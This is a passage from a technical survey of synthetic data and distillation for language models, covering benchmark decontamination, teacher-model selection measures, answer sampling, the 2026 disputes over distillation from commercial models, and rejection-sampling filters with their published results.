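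The results of these measures depend on what the developer compares. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared model-written counseling dialogues with conversations between people. Dialogues from the simplest pipeline used a fairly wide range of counseling strategies and emotions but followed the fewest different courses from start to finish. More samples from such a pipeline add new wording without adding new kinds of conversation.

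**Drift toward easy tasks.** A filter that keeps only good answers also removes tasks that the teacher can't do. A3-Synth lost 678 of its 3,000 tasks this way, including 31% of its forum tasks and 15% of its Wikipedia tasks. Evol-Instruct's rule about "sorry" has the same effect. Developers can watch for the drift by tracking the solve rate, which is the share of several attempts at a task that succeed. When no reference answer exists, *SeRL* uses the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and drops tasks where that share is very high or very low. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

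**Broken tasks.** Some tasks have no correct answer or ask for something the environment can't provide. One of A3-Synth's published examples asks for directions to the "top-rated" street art gallery, but OpenStreetMap has no visitor ratings. The hint requires only that directions appear on the map, so a judge could pass an attempt that picked any gallery. A solve rate of zero can mean that a task is broken or only that it is hard. Every model failed four tasks in the harder version of WorkArena, and Lù and Reddy found from the error messages that the catalog lacked the items to order. Checking examples by hand, as Wang and colleagues did with 200, is still the most direct test.

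**Distance from real requests.** Model-written users are often shallower than real ones. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes most synthetic personas as shallow, and its more detailed profiles came 17% closer to real national results on a personality test than ordinary simulated citizens did. Comparing model-written text directly with human text can mislead, because the style differs even when the underlying task is the same. To avoid this problem with math problems, *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated datasets from between 0.1% and 10% of the GSM8K training problems and compared them with a reference set in which the model had written one new problem for every original. The generated datasets and the reference set share the model's style, so the remaining differences reflect the problems themselves.

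### Keeping test questions out

Generated tasks can also include the questions that developers later use to test the student, in which case the student's score partly measures memory. This can happen when the seeds come from a benchmark, a source document quotes benchmark questions, or the teacher has memorized them.

Decontamination usually starts with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A program looks for the test's n-grams in the training data and flags a match when the overlap is large enough. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) uses runs of eight and flags a test question when more than half of its tokens match. No threshold is clearly right. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), a 20% threshold may produce many false alarms, while an 80% threshold may miss real contamination.

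A filter that looks for shared runs of words can miss a reworded question at any threshold. "Pens cost 2 euros for a pack of 3. What do 12 pens cost?" shares no run of eight words with "A shop sells three pens for two euros. How much is a dozen?" Reworded questions can inflate a student model's score as much as exact copies do. In one experiment in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), contamination with exact questions raised a Mistral model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 29% to 89%, and contamination with reworded questions raised it from 25% to 89%. On MMLU, each kind added about 17 points.

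Some developers therefore add an embedding search, as the security model's team did. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses one to search 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its SFT, preference and RL data. Developers must still decide how similar a task can be to a benchmark question. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes 100 variations on each MATH problem, drawn from the benchmark's training questions. Using training questions this way is ordinary practice, but it also prepares the model for one particular test.

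*Gaperon* (2025) estimates that the training data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, contained 24% of MMLU's questions word for word, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on other data, also did better on the questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the rest of MMLU, by 10.9 points in science and technology and 14.2 in the humanities. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into Meta's data as well.

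The Olmo 3 team wrote a tool that samples n-grams at intervals and, when one matches a test, checks the surrounding text before removing the document. Early versions missed two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD because of a processing error and DROP because its questions are short and depend on a passage. The tool found entire validation and test sets in existing public datasets.

The team then ran midtraining twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the contaminated data and once with the cleaned data. Contamination raised scores substantially on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a math benchmark. Part of that difference may be legitimate learning, because the cleaning also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples. Scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems stayed near zero in both runs. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored higher on it after training on the cleaned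 data. Following a report on another open model, the team attributes this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test.

These results concern midtraining, where leaked questions were a small part of a huge dataset. Leaked questions can have a large effect in SFT, where datasets are far smaller. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen student averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after SFT on 15,000 clean examples from OpenThoughts3. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of every benchmark question, it averaged 53.3%. With the full 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%, which suggests that a developer with enough good data has less reason to cheat.

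## Choosing the teacher and sampling its answers

A model's own test scores are a weak guide to how well it teaches, so the highest scorer is not always the best choice of teacher. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower, and the A3-Synth developers found that a teacher's solve rate did not predict its student's score. Both comparisons involved only three teachers, but larger ones confirm the finding.

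### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, fine-tuned five student models on answers from eleven teachers, covering all 55 pairings. The teachers were open reasoning models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and each answered the same 5,000 competition-style math problems. The researchers drew three sets of answers from each teacher, trained on each set separately and averaged the results. The students were base models, so no earlier post-training could interfere with the comparison.

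The scores below are averages over four math benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

| Teacher | Its own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
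| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
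| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored highest among the teachers but was not the best teacher for any student. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the smallest teacher, was the best for two students and came within a point of the best for the other three. All five students also learned more from Magistral-Small than from GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small.

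Yang and colleagues summarize such patterns with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Averaged over the five students, the correlation with the student's score was 0.23 for the teacher's own score and 0.01 for the teacher's size.

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the right teacher depends heavily on the student. The student does matter, since R1 was the second-best teacher for the Llama student and the seventh-best for Qwen2.5-3B. But some models seem to be good or bad teachers in general. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were among the top four for every student, and Phi was always last.

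Choosing a teacher from the student's own family does not always help. The Llama student learned more from several Qwen models than from Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from Llama. A shared base model more clearly affects the transfer of hidden traits, which can pass from teacher to student through data unrelated to those traits.

### Holding correctness constant

Yang and colleagues trained on each teacher's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so the teachers differed in how often they were correct and in how they wrote. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in correctness in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*. They had nine teachers answer the training questions from three math datasets and kept only the questions that all nine answered correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's answers to those questions.

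More accurate teachers still did not reliably produce more accurate students. The students had seen the same questions with the same correct results, so the differences must have come from how the teachers wrote their solutions.

A drawback of this design is that it removes the questions on which a strong teacher has an advantage. The researchers kept 90% of the questions from GSM8K, which are easy, but only 29% of those from DeepScaleR, a harder collection. A strong teacher may still be worth using for problems that weaker ones can't solve.

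### The rank-surprisal ratio

If correctness and teacher strength aren't enough to choose answers by, a developer needs another way to predict which ones will help a given student. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that they calculate by running the student over the teacher's text once, without training the student.

The measure combines two quantities. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The rank-surprisal ratio of a reasoning trace $x$ with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ is

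$$\mathrm{RSR}(x)=\frac{\sum_k \min\big(\mathrm{rank}(t_k),\,100\big)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k\mid x_{<k})},$$

where $x_{<k}$ is the prompt and everything before position $k$. The cap of 100 prevents a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. A lower ratio is better.

Three invented tokens show how it behaves:

| Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
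| 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 6.91 | 7.2 |

Training on the first token teaches the student little because it would probably have written that token anyway. The second scores best because the student seldom writes it but already ranks it among the few plausible options. The third is so unlike what the student usually writes that, according to the researchers, the student has trouble learning it.

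Surprisal alone isn't enough to make this distinction, because the best traces fall in the middle of its range. For Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's traces had an average surprisal of 0.55, and the student trained on them scored 47.6. Qwen3-8B's traces had a surprisal of 0.65 and led to a score of 52.0, while GPT-OSS-20B's had a surprisal of 1.36 and led to a score of 42.7. A developer who picked the traces with the lowest surprisal would choose Magistral-Small's. The ratio is lowest for Qwen3-8B, the best of the three teachers, at 2.89, compared with 3.09 for Magistral-Small and 3.83 for GPT-OSS-20B.

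Across the five students, the ratio's average correlation with the final scores was 0.86. No other measure that Yang and colleagues tested exceeded 0.65. The 0.86 comes from rankings of only eleven teachers, and it falls to 0.70 when the cap is 50 or is removed.

A more demanding test is to build a dataset with the ratio and train on it. For each of the 5,000 problems, the researchers had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and selected one:

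| Selection rule | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Lowest ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| Best single teacher, chosen afterwards | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |

Selecting by the ratio did about as well as using the best single teacher, which the developer would not know in advance. But it required 165,000 traces to make a dataset of 5,000.

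Yang and colleagues also tried a use that takes less compute, in which they took 200 traces from each of six candidate teachers and chose the teacher with the lowest average ratio. For every student, this was Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which was the best or second-best choice each time. But that model also had the highest test score of the six, so choosing the teacher by test score would have given the same result.

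### Student-centric answer sampling

Hu and colleagues prefer answers that require small changes to the student's parameters. During training, the gradient specifies how to change each parameter to make an answer more likely, and two correct answers to the same question can require changes of very different sizes.

Calculating a gradient for every candidate would be slow, so they estimate the cost of answer $a$ to question $q$ from a single pass through the student:

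$$S(q,a)=(1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2+\lambda\,d_A\,d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q).$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the average surprisal of the answer's tokens and the question's tokens. The student represents each token as a vector, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of those vectors over the answer and the question, after scaling each vector to length one. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The question is the same for all its candidate answers, so their ranking depends on how surprising each answer is and on how closely its token vectors resemble one another and those of the question.

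The full method, student-centric answer sampling (SCAS), works as follows for math:

1. Thirty teachers answer each question, and an automatic check removes the wrong answers. About 25 per question remain on MATH and 17 on DeepScaleR.
2. The student processes each remaining answer, which gives its estimated cost.
3. The program sorts the answers by cost and picks one at random from the cheapest fifth.
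4. The student trains on the selected answers. The program then recalculates all the costs with the updated student, for three rounds in total.

Always taking the single cheapest answer gave worse results, which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimate.

On Qwen2.5-7B, SCAS averaged 60.3 over six benchmarks. The next-best method, a gradient-based measure called GRACE, averaged 56.8, and the rank-surprisal ratio averaged 46.9. A version of the ratio that scores individual answers did worse, at 41.9. The ratio also trailed SCAS and GRACE on the two smaller Qwen students. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had found the ratio far ahead of GRACE.

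The two methods rest on conflicting ideas about what helps a student. The SCAS cost rises with surprisal, so that method favors familiar text, while the ratio favors surprising text as long as its tokens rank high. On the 7B student, the average correlation with the true size of the gradient was 0.84 for the estimated SCAS cost and −0.63 for the answer-level ratio, so the two methods will often favor opposite answers.

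Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues taught base models from traces of up to 31,000 tokens, so their students had to learn a new way of working. Hu and colleagues used students that had already been through post-training, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. Unfamiliar text may harm such students more. After training with several of the weaker methods, the 7B student scored about 20% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which suggests that training had damaged it. Hu and colleagues' main comparison omits the students' scores before training, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

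Neither team's measure has yet performed well in the other team's tests. A developer can learn more from a small trial, with a few thousand answers from each of two or three candidate teachers, than from either measure.

### When the best teacher changes

The best teacher can also depend on the stage of training. In *Ministral 3*, Mistral's Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) describe models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that learned from larger teachers' token probabilities in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but the students benefited from the Medium model in post-training.

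The pretraining result may be partly due to how Mistral made the students. Mistral created the 14B model by removing parts of Mistral Small, so that student was a reduced copy of its teacher.

A post-trained teacher was better than a base model even for pretraining, mainly in math and code. For supervised fine-tuning, a teacher with preference training was consistently better than one without it, and the benefit remained after the student's own preference training.

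In *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), Wu, Xiao and colleagues found that a strong model taught poorly. Their goal was a student that could apply rules and facts from a long document. They had three teachers answer the same questions about some 3,500 documents, then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each set of answers. They tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 such tasks, where it had scored 13.7% before training.

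| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Teacher's reasoning (median tokens) | Student's reasoning (median tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 did best on the tasks but produced the weakest student, though that student was effectively tied with GLM-5.2's. Each student reasoned at about the same length as its teacher. The researchers' explanation is that Kimi-K3 can solve these tasks with little reasoning but its student can't. In one example, the model had to play a grumpy neighbor who refuses to answer personal questions. Kimi-K3's student wrote 155 tokens of reasoning and overlooked that rule, while the Qwen teacher's student wrote 408 and checked each rule in turn.

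A later experiment fits this explanation. After RL with a penalty for long reasoning, the student's median trace fell to about 4,000 tokens. Its score fell to 20.9%, compared with 24.6% for RL without the penalty. Still, three teachers are too few to show that length was the cause, and the most successful one came from the same model family as the student.

The choice of teacher mattered less on CL-bench after RL, where the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 scored 24.5% and 24.6%. It mattered a lot on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the student scored 57.7 before training, 55.7 after learning from GLM-5.2 and 71.7 after learning from Qwen3.8. A developer who compares teachers on only one benchmark may miss a drop like this on another.

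### Sampling the answers

**Temperature.** The temperature setting that Hinton and colleagues used to flatten a teacher's probabilities also affects the answers sampled from it. At a temperature below 1, the most likely tokens become even more likely. If a teacher assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09. Near zero, the teacher almost always picks the top token, so repeated samples are nearly identical. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers but also more mistakes.

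Developers usually exclude the least likely tokens as well. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely. Yang and colleagues used each teacher's recommended settings, which for the Qwen models were a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. Neither team varied the temperature in these comparisons, so their results don't show which temperature produces the best training data.

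**Answers per prompt.** A developer can sample several answers to each prompt and either train on all of them, as the OpenThoughts team did with sixteen, or pick the best. How much picking helps depends on the selection rule. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which picked one of 33 traces, choosing the trace with the lowest surprisal did only slightly better or slightly worse than choosing at random for three of the five students. Choosing by the ratio added 6 to 9 points for all five.

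**Reasoning length.** Longer traces aren't reliably better. Selecting the longest of the 33 raised the Llama student's score by five points over random selection but lowered the Qwen3-4B student's by almost three. Very long traces can also reach the token limit and break off before the answer. Yang and colleagues resampled up to ten times when that happened, and fewer than 1% of their final traces were incomplete.

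Long reasoning can also appear where developers don't want it. When the Ministral team added more long reasoning traces to their chat models' training data, science and math scores rose, but the models' ordinary answers began to include backtracking and internal monologue. Their 3B reasoning model became repetitive after ordinary SFT and sometimes never stopped generating text. Training it on a teacher's token probabilities reduced the problem.

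Some developers polish the teacher's reasoning traces before training. Wu and colleagues report that the original traces worked better than a polished version, even when the answer failed some of the grading criteria.

Mixing teachers at random did not help in Yang and colleagues' data. Each student trained on a random selection from all eleven teachers scored between 0.4 and 1.3 points below its average across the eleven single-teacher results.

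Matching teachers to prompts works better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, collected answers from every teacher to 2,500 prompts and scored each answer by

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{quality}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{learnability}}.$$

The researchers measured an answer's quality with a reward model or, in math, by checking the result. They measured learnability as the average log-probability that the student assigned to the answer's tokens. They then trained a small model, called a router, to predict from the prompt alone which teacher's answer would score highest. After that, only the predicted teacher had to answer each prompt. With 20 teachers and 100,000 prompts, a developer would need about 150,000 answers, including those for training the router, instead of two million.

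The router sent over 95% of prompts to the smaller teachers. Across five students, training on the resulting data beat training on the strongest teacher's answers alone by 2.7 to 5.6 points on average. It beat training on a single well-matched teacher's answers by only 0.9 to 1.8 points, so much of the gain came from avoiding the strongest teacher.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that precedes the conversation. A developer can use one to shape the teacher's answers and then delete it from the training examples. For instance, the teacher might receive the instruction "Use plain words and admit when you are unsure", while the student is trained only on the user's question and the teacher's answer. The student then learns to answer plainly and admit uncertainty without the instruction. But if the answer relies on facts in the deleted prompt, the student learns to state facts it was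 never given.

Developers can also keep a system prompt in the training data so that the model shows a behavior only when the prompt is present. The Ministral team put a special prompt before the long reasoning traces for its reasoning models. The team also used such prompts in the chat experiment, but the unwanted monologues still appeared.

### Access to a teacher's outputs

A developer may be unable to obtain a teacher's full reasoning, the most useful part of its output. Many companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, and some of these APIs return only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. A student trained on such data learns from the answers without the full reasoning that led to them. The A3-Synth developers suspected this was why more reasoning by Gemini produced a worse student. Anyone who runs an open-weight model,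 whose parameters are public, can record its full reasoning. All eleven of Yang and colleagues' teachers were open-weight models.

Companies' terms of use also commonly forbid customers from training a competing model on the outputs. But plenty of distillation is permitted. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, developers distill their own large models into smaller ones, and some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let business customers do the same. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorized distillation from the adversarial kind.

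The dispute became prominent in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (The Deep View, 2026) describes a memo about DeepSeek that OpenAI sent to US lawmakers the same month. In April, Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded such use as a breach of contract because it was meant to train competing models.

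In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in violation of the terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and allege that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

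Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The accusers also have a commercial interest, and Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as leading champions of the investigation.

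In May, an article from Fudan University, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), had already disputed the earlier accusations. It describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that US companies have recast as intellectual property theft. The article is an academic response and does not represent any of the six companies.

Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.2, the three teachers in Wu and colleagues' study, all come from companies that the advisory names. If the allegations are right, a student trained on these teachers' answers could be learning indirectly from Claude or GPT, even if its developer never uses a US company's API.

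The advisory recommends that US companies watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company would also give altered answers to any honest customer it suspects by mistake. Defenses that spoil the training data can also fail once a developer trains the student further.

Copyright may offer the companies little help. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that copyright requires a human author, a rule that a US appeals court applied to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If a model's answer has no human author, there is no copyright for training on it to infringe. Karim adds that copyright protects expression, not the methods or behavior that a student picks up. The court decisions behind this argument concerned telephone listings, AI authorship and software menus, so a court ruling directly on distillation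 could still disagree.

Contract law gives the companies a more direct claim, but generally only against those who accepted the terms, so it is harder to use against a developer who finds the outputs in a public dataset. An article in Just Security argues that the US government should respond to Chinese distillation by applying its existing legal powers in stages.

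## Filtering answers with checks

After the teacher model generates answers to the prompts, developers run a series of checks and discard the answers that fail. They usually start with the checks that need the least compute, so that those that need more have fewer answers to process.

### From format to correctness

The first checks concern format and length. The pipeline in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) keeps an answer only if it contains both a reasoning trace and a final answer. It drops answers in which the teacher called a software tool, because the student was not learning to use tools. It also drops answers too long for the student's training context, as measured with the student's tokenizer, because the teacher's may give a different count.

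A tight length limit can remove a lot of data. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), 7.7% of the traces were longer than 24,000 characters, 19.5% were longer than 8,192 and 37.4% were longer than 3,072. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so a tight limit probably removes the hard prompts first.

A language detector finds traces that switch languages partway through, such as from English to Chinese. Counting repeated phrases finds traces in which the teacher got stuck in a loop. Deduplication removes near-copies of an answer.

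Developers usually check correctness last, and the method depends on the task. For math, a plain text comparison with the reference answer would reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so many use Math-Verify, a tool that compares the values. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) used Math-Verify first and then had a small Qwen model check the answers again.

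For code, the developers run the program against unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Unit tests catch only the errors they cover. If none of the test lists for a sorting function repeat a number, a function that also deletes duplicates will pass.

Some prompts set constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required heading. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) scores each answer by the share of constraints it meets and has the teacher retry until an answer scores at least 0.9. An answer can therefore miss one constraint out of ten, but not one out of five.

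When developers have no reference answer or tests, they can sample several answers from the teacher and keep those that match the most common result. This fails when the teacher keeps repeating the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of rejection sampling

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the developer samples $k$ answers independently. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is

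$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each sampled answer to a hard prompt has a probability $p=0.1$ of being correct, sixteen samples have about an 81% chance of including at least one correct answer. The expected number of correct answers in $k$ samples is $kp$, which is 1.6 for this prompt and 14.4 for an easy one with $p=0.9$. If half the prompts are hard and half are easy, only 10% of the kept answers come from hard prompts.

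Capping the number of answers per prompt reduces the imbalance:

| Rule | Kept per easy prompt | Kept per hard prompt | Hard prompts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 14.4 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Keep at most four | 4.0 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Keep at most one | 1.0 | 0.8 | 45% |

A cap on the number of answers kept per prompt discards answers to easy prompts but adds none to hard ones. To get more correct answers to hard prompts, the developer has to sample those prompts more often. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, collecting four correct answers takes about 4.4 attempts on average at $p=0.9$ and 40 at $p=0.1$.

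Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular math dataset that had no new answers for 51% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. They tried two remedies, both using a 7-billion-parameter math model to write the answers. The first collected 40 correct answers for every problem. The second collected more correct answers for harder problems, in proportion to the share of attempts that failed, with up to 192 for the hardest. Both limited the number of attempts, since the model may never solve some problems. Each method produced a dataset of about 590,000 examples, and students trained on either one did better than students trained on the same number of examples from ordinary rejection sampling.

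*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that uses less compute by giving problems 2, 10 or 100 attempts, depending on their difficulty. For a problem with a success rate of $p=0.02$ per attempt, going from 2 attempts to 100 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 4% to 87%.

### Wrong answers that pass

A check can also pass wrong answers, and the damage depends on how often the teacher is right. If the teacher is right with probability $r$, and the check passes a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the share of kept answers that are right is

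$$\text{purity}=\frac{ar}{ar+b(1-r)}.$$

A check might pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, about 96% of the kept answers are right. If the teacher is right only 10% of the time, that share falls to about 51%.

Sampling hard prompts more often doesn't solve this problem. In a hundred attempts at $r=0.1$, an average of 9.5 right answers and 9 wrong ones pass the check. Making the check stricter helps much more. If it passes only 1% of wrong answers, purity at $r=0.1$ rises to about 91%. Multiple-choice questions are especially risky, because a random guess among five options matches the reference 20% of the time.

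### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer can match the reference even though the reasoning is wrong. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, measured how often this happened on multiple-choice questions about dates. Their teacher, a version of GPT-3, gave 170 correct answers. The researchers read the reasoning behind each one and found that 28% had errors or misleading steps, which left 123 good examples. They then trained three small GPT-3 students on different selections:

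| Training examples | 0.3B student | 1.3B student | 6.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 with a correct answer | 17.1 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| The 123 with good reasoning | 17.1 | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| A random 123 of the 170 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

Filtering with the answer check alone produced better students than hand-picking examples with good reasoning, but only because it kept more examples. When the training sets were the same size, the hand-picked examples were better for the two larger students. The smallest student never did better than guessing. With sets of equal size, the 6.7B student's advantage from the hand-picked examples was five questions on a test of only 111.

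Newer pipelines automate the second step. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025), a judge model removes traces that pass the answer check but contain invented or invalid steps.

Sometimes developers cause the bad reasoning themselves. When a teacher can't solve a problem, a common fix is to show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested the effect on Qwen3-8B. The model solved the same 935 math problems with and without the answer in its prompt. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

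The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. It scored 95.1% after training on solutions written without access to the answer and 78.9% after training on solutions written with it, though both training sets had passed the same answer check. On the harder AIME problems, the two trained models scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

The harmful solutions tended to work backward from the answer. In 42% of them, the answer appeared within the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 13% of the others. A student that learns this habit is likely to do badly on new problems, where it has no answer to start from.

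Asking the model to justify the answer caused most of the drop in the student's score. When the researchers still showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it scored about 94%. Showing the answer only for problems the model had failed still lowered the score by 4 points. Making more attempts without the answer is therefore a safer way to cover hard prompts. Lee and colleagues found a similar drop in code but none on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require little derivation.

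### Why a filter may bring no gain

The OpenThoughts experiments showed no clear benefit from filtering answers, and several later studies had similar results. A filter might fail to help because it leaves too little data, removes the hard prompts, or discards wrong answers that contain useful reasoning.

Having fewer examples explains the result of Ho and colleagues, but not that of OpenThoughts, which compared datasets of equal size. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) also kept the size constant, by sampling sixteen answers per prompt, removing the wrong ones, and repeating some of the right ones to get back to sixteen. Students still did worse than those trained on unfiltered answers. The filter may have hurt by leaving fewer different answers, since repeating answers doesn't add variety.

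The evidence on hard prompts conflicts. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested a filter that keeps only examples that two teachers both solve. The filter mostly removed problems that only the stronger teacher could solve, and it lowered the students' average accuracy on 15 reasoning tasks. Without the filter, the stronger teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's. The filter also shrank the dataset, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing hard problems or from having fewer examples.

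In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that hard prompts mattered much less. A Qwen3-8B base model trained on many answers to 444 problems that it already solved at least seven times out of eight improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. In another test, 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked as well as 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Their student models were learning to reason step by step, which they could also learn from easy problems. Tong and colleagues' student models may have depended more on the content of the problems.

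To test the value of wrong answers directly, researchers have trained students on nothing else. Yu and colleagues sampled 48,000 solutions from Qwen3-4B, of which 22,222 were right and 25,778 wrong, and trained separate students on each group. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) used teachers smaller than their students. The table shows some of the results, with scores in percent:

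| Teacher | Student | Test | Before training | Right only | Wrong only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Math | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
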